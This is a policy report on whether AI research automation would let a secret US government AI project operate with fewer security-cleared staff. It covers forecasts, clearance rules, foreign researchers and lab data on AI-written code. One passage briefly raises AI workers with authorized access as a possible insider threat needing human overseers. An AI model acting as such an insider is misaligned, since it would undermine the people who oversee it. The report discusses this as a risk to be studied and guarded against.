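# Whether Automated AI Research Would Let a Classified AI Project Run With Fewer People

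## The staffing argument for a classified AI project

A classified AI project is a state-run or state-controlled effort to secretly build frontier AI, the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. In the United States, private companies build these models and sell access to them. In a classified project, the work would be secret by law, and only people with a security clearance could take part.

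A security clearance is an official decision, made after a background investigation, that a person may receive secret information. Commentators usually assume a frontier AI project would require TS/SCI, a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information. A compartment is a part of a secret program whose details are shared only with people who need them, so an engineer who keeps the computers running might never learn how the researchers designed the model. Cleared people handle this material in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building protected against eavesdropping.

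A classified AI project would be hard to staff. The people who know how to train a frontier model work mostly for a handful of companies, and many of them could not get a security clearance quickly or at all, often because they are foreign nationals. But AI systems have begun to do part of the work of AI researchers and engineers. This is called AI research automation. In its most limited form, a model writes code that an engineer asks for. With more automation, an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as code and networks) runs a whole experiment, and with the most, a system chooses which experiments are worth running. The staffing argument is that if AI systems can do enough of this work, a government would need to clear fewer people.

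### Proposals for a government project

The best-known forecast of a secret American AI project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In June 2024 he published a 165-page essay online, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* (Fortune, 2025). In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the United States will have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or surpasses people across the whole range of mental work.

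Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement like the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, not a military takeover of the labs. It would perhaps be a joint venture between cloud companies, AI labs and the government, with the labs merging more or less voluntarily and Congress paying trillions of dollars for chips and power. The core research team, which he puts at "a few hundred researchers", would move to a secure location. They would undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work from a SCIF, and have less freedom to leave. He thinks no private company can withstand espionage alone, and he does not want a chief executive to have sole control of what he regards as a decisive weapon. He calls his claim descriptive, although he also argues at length that the project is the only sane option. He expects AI agents to start automating software engineering widely by 2027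 or 2028, the same years the researchers would be moving.

Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have fared worse than his technical ones. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay against events up to May 21, 2026, and judged that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts he examined had come true, gained support or were on track. He found that the labs had not merged and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. This is one person's audit, and Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2027–28 or later.

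The idea reached Congress within months. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China, sent its annual report to the leaders of both chambers on November 19, 2024 (*2024 Executive Summary*, 2024, cover letter). The top recommendation of 32, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb in the Second World War. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the new program would have to run through contracts with AI companies, a less dramatic arrangement than the closed government laboratory the comparison suggests. He said the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. A freelance journalist who writes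 The Obsolete Newsletter called the commission's evidence for such a race threadbare.

The most detailed of the three proposals is *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI. They spent twelve months studying how a national project could work and how it might fail, and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. They define superintelligence as AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. They conclude that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Outside readers can check little of this, because many of the sources are anonymous and the report has some passages blacked out.

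Harris and Harris include both halves of the staffing argument in their report. They treat the labs' own employees as a large security problem, partly because many are Chinese nationals, and they expect AI research to become mostly or entirely automated soon. In setting out the scope of their work, they leave open whether the government should nationalize the labs or put them under contract.

### How likely a government-led project is

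These works treat a government project as inevitable or urgent. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gives a more careful estimate, based on a three-hour online forecasting workshop. The organizers listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part: six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, with past posts in places such as the Defense Department and the CIA. Following the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each person first forecast alone, then saw everyone else's numbers and reasons under pseudonyms. They then looked at historical data, discussed the question, and forecast again. The organizers averaged the final forecasts without pressing for agreement.

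The organizers set the threshold for "advanced AI" at a system they call AIR-10, which makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving AI algorithms and designs. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare the results blind. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop developing the model and also acquired the finished model to deploy as it saw fit. Regulation, inspection or a later purchase did not count.

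On average, the participants gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build AIR-10, assuming it first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. The policy experts gave 40% and the forecasters 28%. The participants also divided the total probability among five forms such a project might take.

| Form of project | What it means | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more labs in one project | 14% |
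| Private contractor | One company agrees to build the system under contract | 9% |
| Government lab | One government lab does the work from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalization | The work starts in a company and finishes in a government lab | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to build the system | 3% |

The consortium and the private contractor together account for two thirds of the probability. In either case the government would mostly take over an existing workforce rather than recruit a research staff from nothing, and if the work were secret it would have to clear those employees in their current jobs or do without them. Staffing was also part of the participants' reasoning. They thought that a shortage of in-house expertise would push the government toward private developers, and that it would prefer the less coercive arrangements because these let it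 draw on a wide range of private-sector talent.

The participants were not asked whether the project would be classified. The closest question was who would control it. On average, they gave a 46% chance that a government-led project would fall under the military or intelligence agencies rather than a civilian department such as Energy. Multiplying this by their average estimate for a government-led project gives about a 16% chance of a project under military or intelligence control. This is only a rough estimate of the chance of a classified project, since civilian departments can run classified work and the military can run unclassified work.

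These figures are all uncertain. The average 90% interval around the 34% ran from 11% to 61%. Historical data gave a higher figure of 59%, which the organizers reached by sorting 35 American innovations into five classes and weighting the classes equally. The government had led 78% of the very large projects but only 23% of past AI developments. When the organizers wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that "transformative AI" would come from a government project at 13%. Participants barely changed their forecasts after discussion, which suggests that three hours was not enough to settle their disagreements. They also made their forecasts before the events of 2026.

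An AIR-10 system, which speeds up researchers tenfold, would let a project run with far fewer of them. But a government project that built the first such system would have to do so with weaker tools and therefore more people. The saving would be largest for a project that started later or took over a company that already had the system.

### The government's position in December 2026

Over the past few months the US government has moved much closer to the AI companies, but no one has publicly reported that it has begun building a frontier model of its own.

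In late September 2026, President Trump met AI executives at the White House, and their companies signed a voluntary safety accord that Trump called "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). On October 4 he set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The task force's members include the defense secretary, and the Pentagon's head of research is a vice chair, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group has 120 days to report, so its recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027.

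The Force's known tasks concern the supervision of private developers, although its membership would suit a body planning a secret project. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), a partisan account, reports that the Force adopted a charter at its first meeting in mid-October and asked the president's science advisers to study risks in three areas, including cybersecurity and the control of models. Clayton has said he wants the government to know about each step the developers take without holding them back. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) covered the November launch of a separate Justice Department unit, whose job is to protect American AI from foreign states and fraudsters.

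When the government uses AI for secret work, it relies on AI companies' models. In September the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off the models of one company, Anthropic (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying, wants access to all AI models and has a leading part in a voluntary testing program (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Its need to ask for access suggests that it has no frontier model of its own. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China has stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can use to run it) and so has fuller access to American frontier models than the US government has.

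Politics could change this. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the incoming House speaker had declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Proposals in the autumn ranged from a bipartisan commission (Baird, 2026, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*) to outright public ownership (Ackerman, 2026, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*). Nationalization would give the government the staff and models a classified project would need, though it need not mean secrecy.

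A classified project would try to leave no public trace, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none exists. It is somewhat better evidence against a large project, which would have to hire well-known researchers away from AI companies and buy enormous numbers of chips.

### The argument in steps

The proposals supply the pieces of the staffing argument, which runs as follows.

1. Skilled people are the scarce input. A government can buy chips and pay for electricity, but few people know how to train a frontier model.
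2. Only some of these people can get a clearance, and fewer still can get one quickly.
3. AI systems can do much of the work that these people do.
4. A project that uses such systems therefore needs fewer cleared people to reach the same result.
5. Such a project is therefore easier to staff, and easier to hide.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims of fact, and each may be true to a degree. Steps 4 and 5 are inferences and could be wrong even if those claims are true. The argument requires only that the number of people who need clearances falls far enough to make a difference, not that a project could run with no people.

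Critics can argue against step 1 that a frontier project also employs data center technicians, security staff and many others, and that chips or power may run short before researchers do. They can argue against step 2 that a government in a hurry can speed up clearances or bend its own rules, which would make the problem that automation solves smaller than it seems. The dispute over step 3 is about how much research AI systems do, as opposed to how much code they write, and how far to trust companies' figures about their own products.

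Step 4 draws the most objections. If researchers become more productive, a lab may run more experiments instead of cutting staff. The remaining work may require research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile problems and experiments and interpreting their results, and the people who have it may be the hardest to get security clearances for. The project also needs staff who check the AI systems' work and can understand and stop the systems.

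One objection to step 5 is that AI workers with authorized access may themselves be an insider threat, so the project would replace one security problem with another. Even with a small staff, a project may not stay hidden if its data centers are in plain view. Other critics accept that having fewer people would make a secret project easier to run, and object to this because fewer people could refuse an order or report a crime.

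## The people such a project needs and how many could be cleared

The staffing argument depends on how many cleared people a secret project would need and how many suitable people could get a clearance. There is no public count of either, only estimates for parts of both.

### The jobs to fill

A frontier AI project employs many people who do no AI research. The table lists the main jobs, and the last column gives a rough judgment of whether automating AI research could reduce the number of people in each.

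| Job | What these people do | Could AI research automation reduce the number? |
|---|---|---|
| Research leaders | Set the research program and decide which large experiments get chips | A little; the work depends on research taste |
| Researchers | Devise methods, design experiments and interpret results | Partly |
| Research engineers | Write and test the code for experiments and training runs | Yes, probably more than in any other job |
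| Infrastructure engineers | Keep thousands of chips working together | Partly; AI can fix software but cannot replace a failed part |
| Data-center builders and operators | Build the site and supply power and cooling | No |
| Security and counterintelligence staff | Guard the site and its networks, vet colleagues and look for spies | No; AI may help them monitor, but this is not AI research |
| Evaluators | Test models for dangerous abilities and unreliable behavior | Partly; AI can run tests, but people have to decide what the results mean |
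| Managers and government supervisors | Run budgets, contracts and staff, and answer to officials | No |

These jobs would not all need the same clearance. According to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, the government grades positions by the damage a person in them could do and scales its investigations to match. An electrician who leaves before the chips arrive might need a much lighter check than an engineer who can copy the model weights. Builders would still need some vetting. Harris and Harris want a new data center with security designed in from the start, because they fear that China could use Chinese-made components for spying or sabotage.

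A shortage of builders could delay a project no matter how much research AI systems did. At a public event called "Winning the AI Race", someone asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, how the administration planned to recruit the world's best AI talent. Lawfare reported that he spoke mostly about electricians, heating and cooling technicians and other skilled workers. He affirmed the value of attracting top scientists only near the end of his answer and proposed no visa reforms.

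The government would also need its own technical experts, even if a private company did all the research. Under federal contracting rules, only government employees may make certain decisions on the government's behalf, and an agency must have staff who know enough to judge a contractor's work. An Institute for Law & AI study of how quickly the government could bring in outside AI specialists during a crisis found that the government's own expert teams, at places such as the national laboratories, are typically small and overextended. The leading AI companies, by contrast, employ hundreds of people who work on model safety and security, so a classified project would probably have to look for its evaluators in the same companies as its researchers.

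### The size of a research team

The most useful headcount comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which proposes a treaty to halt dangerous AI research. To find out whether governments could keep track of the people able to do that research, Scher and colleagues counted the contributors credited on six models.

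| Model | Company | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 168 |

These add up to 2,708 people, about four fifths of them credited by the three American companies. Scher and colleagues raised the total to about 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough detail to count. So the 5,000 is partly a guess, and it includes staff at Chinese companies, whom an American project could not use.

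A government would need only one team, so the count for a single model is a better guide than the total. By that measure, a frontier model takes between about 170 and 1,100 technical people. Aschenbrenner's guess of a few hundred researchers for the core team of a government project falls within this range. Credit lists are a crude measure, however, because companies decide whom to credit and the lists do not distinguish people who worked on the model for two years from people who helped for a week.

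Many of these people may be replaceable. Scher and colleagues write that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is widely thought to be critical to frontier development. They cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then the head of Amazon's AGI research lab, guessed that he would give a huge computing budget to fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model. This is one executive's opinion, but his job included hiring such people, so he had reason to think about the question.

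If Luan is right, these people work for several rival companies, and a single project would need only some of them. It could probably train other staff to do the more routine work on a large model. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and some of them could learn to do this work. Automation would make routine work less of a problem anyway, but the project would still need the small critical group, so it matters a great deal whether those people can get clearances.

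The same authors estimate that the companies that design and make AI chips employ about a million people. A project could buy chips from these companies like any other customer, without clearing their employees.

### How many researchers come from abroad

The best available measurement, reported by Just Security, comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It found that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them may still be able to get a clearance, because the figure includes immigrants who have since become citizens and Americans who studied abroad.

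The other 30% were born and educated in the United States, so nearly all of them must be citizens, which sets a minimum. Suppose a critical group of 150 people, all working in the United States, had the same mix. About 45 would almost certainly be citizens, along with an unknown number of the other 105. A project that needed only a few dozen people from this group might find them among the citizens, if those citizens had the right skills and agreed to join. If it needed most of the group, its success would depend on how many of the others were naturalized citizens, and no one has published that number.

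Just Security also cites the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, which found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degrees in China. The figure is based on where people studied, and some of them may since have become Americans. Conference authors also differ from the staff of frontier labs, who publish less of their work.

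Harris and Harris come closest to addressing nationality, the question that matters for clearances. They write that "a large fraction" of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals. Their investigation relied on interviews, and the companies do not publish the nationalities of their staff. People inside a lab would know roughly who their colleagues are but could easily misjudge the proportion. Harris and Harris also argue for a secure national project, and their case is stronger if the fraction is large. The measured data are consistent with their claim but cannot confirm it.

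### Citizenship

Only US citizens can get a security clearance. The rule excludes permanent residents, including people who have spent their whole careers at American companies.

As a narrow exception, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which screens people for clearances, can arrange a Limited Access Authorization for a non-citizen. This authorization gives access to limited information and is not a clearance. It might suit a foreign specialist who advises on one well-defined problem, but it would be a poor fit for a researcher who needs to see a model's whole design, read other teams' results and work in a SCIF every day.

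Citizens can also be refused clearance. Adjudicators, the officials who decide clearance cases, follow government-wide guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, foreign contacts and financial vulnerability. Harris and Harris warn that Chinese intelligence uses people with family or financial ties to mainland China, including American citizens. An adjudicator who shared this worry might be slow to clear a naturalized researcher whose parents live in Shanghai, or might refuse the clearance. So the number of citizens in the labs is an upper limit on the number who could be cleared.

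### How long a clearance takes

A Secret clearance takes several months on average, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A TS/SCI clearance takes at least six months and often closer to a year or more. If a project won approval in December 2026 and submitted its staff's paperwork at once, the earliest would start in mid-2027 and many would still be waiting at the end of 2027. They would have to stay in their current jobs while they waited, because a researcher who spent the year away from frontier work would arrive with outdated knowledge.

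Most of the delay comes from the investigation. Investigators interview the applicant and the applicant's family, friends, neighbors, employers and colleagues. The government can speed up the investigation in several ways.

If an initial review of the paperwork turns up no problems, an agency can grant an interim clearance, which lets the person start work while the full investigation continues. Specialists told the Institute that this can save several months. But some agencies restrict people with interim clearances so heavily that those people can do little useful work, and a project that feared spies would have good reason to impose similar restrictions.

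The government can also clear people before it needs them. The Institute recommends a reserve corps of AI specialists who would get clearances in advance, keep their ordinary jobs and report for duty in an emergency. The corps is meant for short-term crisis work, but it would serve a classified project just as well. Outsiders would also find it hard to detect, since a company employee with a clearance looks like any other employee. Some people at the AI companies presumably have clearances already, because the Pentagon uses the companies' models for classified work.

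Clearing the staff would cost very little compared with the chips. A new Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 1,000 people would cost about $5 million. Bureaucratic habits may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Agencies are supposed to accept one another's clearances, but a cleared person who changes agencies can wait weeks or months for the new agency to do so, and contractors may wait longer. These delays would matter to a consortium whose staff came from several companies with different government customers.

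AI could also shorten the vetting. The Pentagon plans to use automated tools to check military-funded academics for ties to China, according to Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026). An inspector general had found that the Pentagon lacked the staff to review more than 27,000 research awards, which two people had been overseeing. David Cattler, who led the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency until September 2025, said such tools are useful for finding patterns in large datasets but should support human analysts, who assess context and intent. University representatives complained that earlier AI-assisted reviews had misread ordinary collaborations with Chinese researchers.

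These checks are for research grants, not clearances, but they suggest that automation would speed up the search through records more than the interviews and the final judgment. They also suggest that false alarms would most affect researchers with Chinese connections, who make up much of the field.

### Drug use, pay and monitoring

Some citizens who could pass the other tests would fail on drug use. The Institute notes that clearance standards may disqualify or discourage people from places like Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common. Most states have legalized marijuana in at least some circumstances, and a few have legalized certain psychedelics, but agencies apply federal standards. Some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others overlook use from several years ago. An agency can also grant a waiver to someone it badly needs, although these waivers don't seem to follow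 consistent standards.

A determined government could remove much of this barrier by telling agencies to use the more lenient practice. It could also greatly shorten the queue for investigations. Relaxing the citizenship rule would be much harder, because the officials who would run the project see excluding foreign nationals as a large part of secrecy.

Pay would also be a problem if the researchers became government employees. The Institute thinks federal pay ceilings would probably make it impossible to match the salaries of hundreds of AI specialists. Many researchers also own shares or stock options in their companies, which could create conflicts of interest during government service, and they might have to sell holdings they expected to grow enormously. If the company did the work under contract, its employees could probably keep their salaries, and much of this problem would go away.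 This is another reason to expect a consortium or a contractor rather than a government lab.

It is also unknown how many researchers would accept the monitoring and confinement that Aschenbrenner expects. The Institute found that much of the talent the government needs has no interest in leaving the private sector for long-term government service, even in ordinary jobs without the isolation of a secret site. People might feel differently in a war, in an open race with China, or if a secret project became the only place where they could work on the most capable models.

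Some of the most valuable people could be unwilling to join. The best researchers have the most alternatives, and a few of them object to military work on principle. A project can offer higher pay through a contractor, but it cannot promise researchers credit for discoveries that must remain secret.

### The June 2026 restriction

In June 2026, the US government briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to frontier models. On June 12, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, then its newest models, to any foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States.

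Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Just Security reports that Anthropic also cut off its own foreign employees, who for a time could not use its best models.

The government issued the order in a private letter and never published it in the Federal Register, the official record of government rules. A second letter, on June 26, exempted "certain trusted partners", according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 and that Anthropic began restoring access to the models. But National Law Review reported in July that Fable returned on July 1 with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic or the government kept some limits on Mythos after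 the formal controls ended.

The order's legal basis long predates AI. The government treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Defense contractors, chip makers and universities have complied with this rule for decades, usually by controlling who can open which files.

AI makes it harder to keep controlled information from foreign employees. A capable model can produce such information on request, so an employee who has never opened a restricted file could still get the equivalent by asking the right question. The risk is greatest with unreleased models, which are typically more capable and less constrained than the public versions.

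Automating AI research makes access to the model part of the job. A researcher who writes all her own code can do useful work without the company's best model, but she can do very little without it if AI agents write the code and run the experiments. A rule that keeps foreign nationals away from the best models would then, in practice, keep them out of frontier research.

The administration had earlier considered going further by banning foreign employees' access to frontier models at American labs, but left the ban out of an executive order in June because the industry objected, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security cites. Yet a week before the letter to Anthropic, a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting".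 Help with vetting would make it easier for companies to keep foreign staff.

### Vetting people by risk

The main alternative to exclusion is to check each person according to what they could steal or damage. The Just Security article sets out a detailed version based on the technology control plan, a written procedure that companies with export-controlled technology already use to decide who may see what. AI labs would adapt it by recording employees' questions to internal models and the models' answers.

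Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or who test whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons, would have their foreign connections reviewed, including regular travel, business ties and dealings with foreign officials. The few who could move the raw model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the strictest vetting, with a long questionnaire and continuous monitoring modeled on the government's clearance process.

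State law complicates vetting. Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where a company that hires an outside firm to investigate an employee must tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. An employee suspected of spying could therefore read the evidence. The article suggests that the government do the sensitive part of the vetting, keep the details and send the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state rules for a small set of sensitive jobs.

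Some people would remain outside the system. A lab would need a separate license for each foreign employee whose work involved controlled technology. Some exceptions to this requirement cover citizens of partner countries but not Chinese citizens, and the government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals to work with military technology. The article proposes keeping those employees away from work such as weapons-related tests while letting them use the models for other purposes.

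Just Security's proposal covers private companies doing unclassified work, and it would not make any foreign national eligible for a clearance. It could still help a classified project indirectly. A company could keep its foreign researchers, vetted according to risk, in an open part of the business and move only a small cleared group into the secret part. The secret group could use everything the open group discovered without sharing its own work. This would work as long as the important advances still came from the open side. Once the secret group had better models, the open researchers would fall behind and contribute less.

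Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the U.S. government must treat AI lab security as a national security responsibility and not leave it to the companies.

### The case against excluding foreigners

Critics of exclusion argue mainly that the researchers would go elsewhere. China recruits foreign scientists through programs such as Qiming, and President Xi Jinping has made winning the competition for talent a national goal for 2035. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm", arguing that it reduces the inflow of talent, shrinks American research capacity and speeds up China's own efforts. Simon accepts tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive fields but wants openness everywhere else. The newsletter Noahpinion's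 *America is still beating China in the AI race* says that pushing out Chinese AI researchers is one of the main ways the administration could waste the American lead.

In a discussion of federal research grants, the Federation of American Scientists describes how rejecting a scientist for security reasons could cause harm. The scientist still has the idea and now has a motive to find other backers. If the government then revokes the scientist's visa, a hostile state is more likely to acquire both the person and the technology.

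This argument applies more strongly to frontier AI than to a typical grant application, because a dismissed lab researcher takes away working knowledge of how a company trains its models, while a rejected applicant takes away one idea. Those who favor exclusion can reply that a spy in the lab may already be passing on the same knowledge, and that someone who leaves stops learning new secrets. Whether exclusion helps or hurts depends on how many foreign researchers are passing on secrets now and how many would go to a rival country if they lost their jobs. No reliable public figures exist for either number.

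How many researchers a project would lose also depends on its form. If the government set up a small cleared team and left the companies alone, foreign researchers could keep their jobs and the talent argument would be much weaker. If it merged the labs and classified their work, as Aschenbrenner imagined, every foreign national on the staff would have to become a citizen, find some narrow permitted role or leave. The merged project would lose many of its researchers at the start, and its managers would have the strongest reason to ask whether AI systems could do the missing work.

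## How much AI research work AI now does

AI systems now write most of the code at some frontier labs and run a growing share of the experiments, but people still choose the research questions and decide what to do with the results. Most of the evidence comes from the labs themselves, which have a commercial interest in making their systems look capable. Staff numbers are a more independent test, and so far they don't show the labs shrinking. Anthropic has more than five times as many employees as it had at the end of 2024.

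### A research project, step by step

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same computing power if it were trained on easy examples before hard ones. She has to decide whether the idea is worth testing, design a test, write the code, run it, read the results and choose what to do next.

AI contributes least to choosing research questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on its own research staff, sorts the output of the company's coding agents by type of work, using categories from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. This share may understate AI's influence, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and a useful suggestion about what to study takes far fewer tokens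 than a computer program. Still, OpenAI says that people set its research priorities. Models can help to rank ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which models sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability.

To design the test, she has to decide what counts as an easy example, how large a model to train and what result would persuade her that the idea works. OpenAI reports that its researchers now give agents higher-level and longer tasks than they did in January. AI can also produce the data for an experiment, which here might be thousands of examples sorted by difficulty. But OpenAI claims only that its agents can carry out "well-defined" research tasks, so a person has already done much of the design before the agent starts.

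AI contributes most to AI research by writing code. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Chan and colleagues put the AI-generated share of new code at Google at 50%. AI also outperforms people on some research code. In a test Anthropic has long run, where the aim is to speed up the training of a model, its models now clearly outperform humans working under the same time limit, according to the Institute for Progress think tank's report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026).

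Once the code works, a researcher has to run it on a group of chips and watch for failures. Agents now do much of the troubleshooting. At OpenAI, technical help and monitoring runs were among the uses of agents that grew most noticeably between January and August. Several teams there used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance has declined this year, and one team has stopped holding them and spends the time improving its systems. The largest training runs are harder to hand over to agents. Engineers monitor them using rules of thumb and step in while they are running, and Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how well AI can help.

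AI can chart the results of finished experiments and find patterns across many of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a benchmark in which an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper, reruns everything and checks that it can reproduce the findings. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later their scores were close to the maximum. However, a researcher testing her own idea has no published findings to check her results against. If she changes the order of the training examples and her model learns more, she still has to work out whether the new order or a bug caused the improvement.

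After an experiment, someone has to decide whether to repeat it, try it on a larger model or drop the idea. At OpenAI, people make these decisions, but AI may be getting good at the smaller ones. According to a summary of Anthropic's June paper on the news site gentic.news, Anthropic's best model chose a better next step in research sessions than the human did 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% the previous November. Choosing the next step is a much smaller decision than choosing the project.

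### The labs' own measures

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures this year on how much their staff rely on AI.

| Measure | Company | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that Claude wrote | Anthropic | Over 80% (May 2026) | 90% (September 2026) |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Anthropic | – | 45 times as much (third quarter of 2026) |
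| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Agents at work at any one time | Anthropic | – | About 30,000 (August 2026) |
| Agent workdays per human workday | OpenAI | Below 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) |
| Successful 4–8 hour tasks in which a person intervened | OpenAI | – | Over half (six months to summer 2026) |

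The figure of over 80% comes from Anthropic's June paper and refers to merged code, meaning code the company has accepted into its shared codebase. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covered it at the time. The 90% figure and the 45-fold increase come from the prospectus.

OpenAI acknowledges that the relationship between the amount of code and research progress is uncertain. An AI system may write a long program where a person would have written a short one, and code for an unneeded experiment adds nothing. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The poll is about six months older than the code figure, and models improved in between, but most of the gap between four and 45 probably comes from counting lines of code instead of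 useful results. The fourfold figure is also uncertain because it relies on people's estimates of their own productivity.

Anthropic tries to measure research work more broadly with its R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top three levels. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, called "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find a problem, work out what to do about it, build and test a solution, and deploy it.

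In August, Claude led 26% of the work that Anthropic measured. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so in roughly two thirds of it a person was still directing the AI closely. None had reached AL5.

A person is involved in every task at AL3 and AL4, so a government cannot use the index to work out how many people it could do without. A task that used to take a supervisor a day could count as led by Claude whether she now spends ten minutes on it or half the day.

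Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. A model that overrated AI's contribution would raise the score, and outsiders cannot check the records. But if Anthropic used the same method in February and August, small rating errors could not have produced the rise from under 1% to 26%.

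The roughly 30,000 agents, between five and six for every employee, were doing research and engineering on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. This number measures activity, since an agent that fails counts as much as one that succeeds.

By OpenAI's measurements, AI agents in its research organization ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked until June 2026. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Over 250 working days, that would be more than $150,000 a year, comparable to a salary. A tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 a day.

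These figures cover everyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure and manage projects, so they are more useful for estimating the staff of a classified project than figures for scientists alone. But the agents' running time is a poor measure of how many people they could replace, because an agent can run overnight on a task that a person would have finished in an hour or never started.

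### OpenAI's "research intern"

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal it set in autumn 2025 of having an automated research intern by September. OpenAI defines the intern as an AI system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met the goal.

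OpenAI also published evidence of how much help the agents need. It estimated how long a person would need for each task that its researchers gave to agents, then checked whether the agent succeeded and whether anyone had to step in. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI adds that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so they probably need even more help with tasks that would take a person several days.

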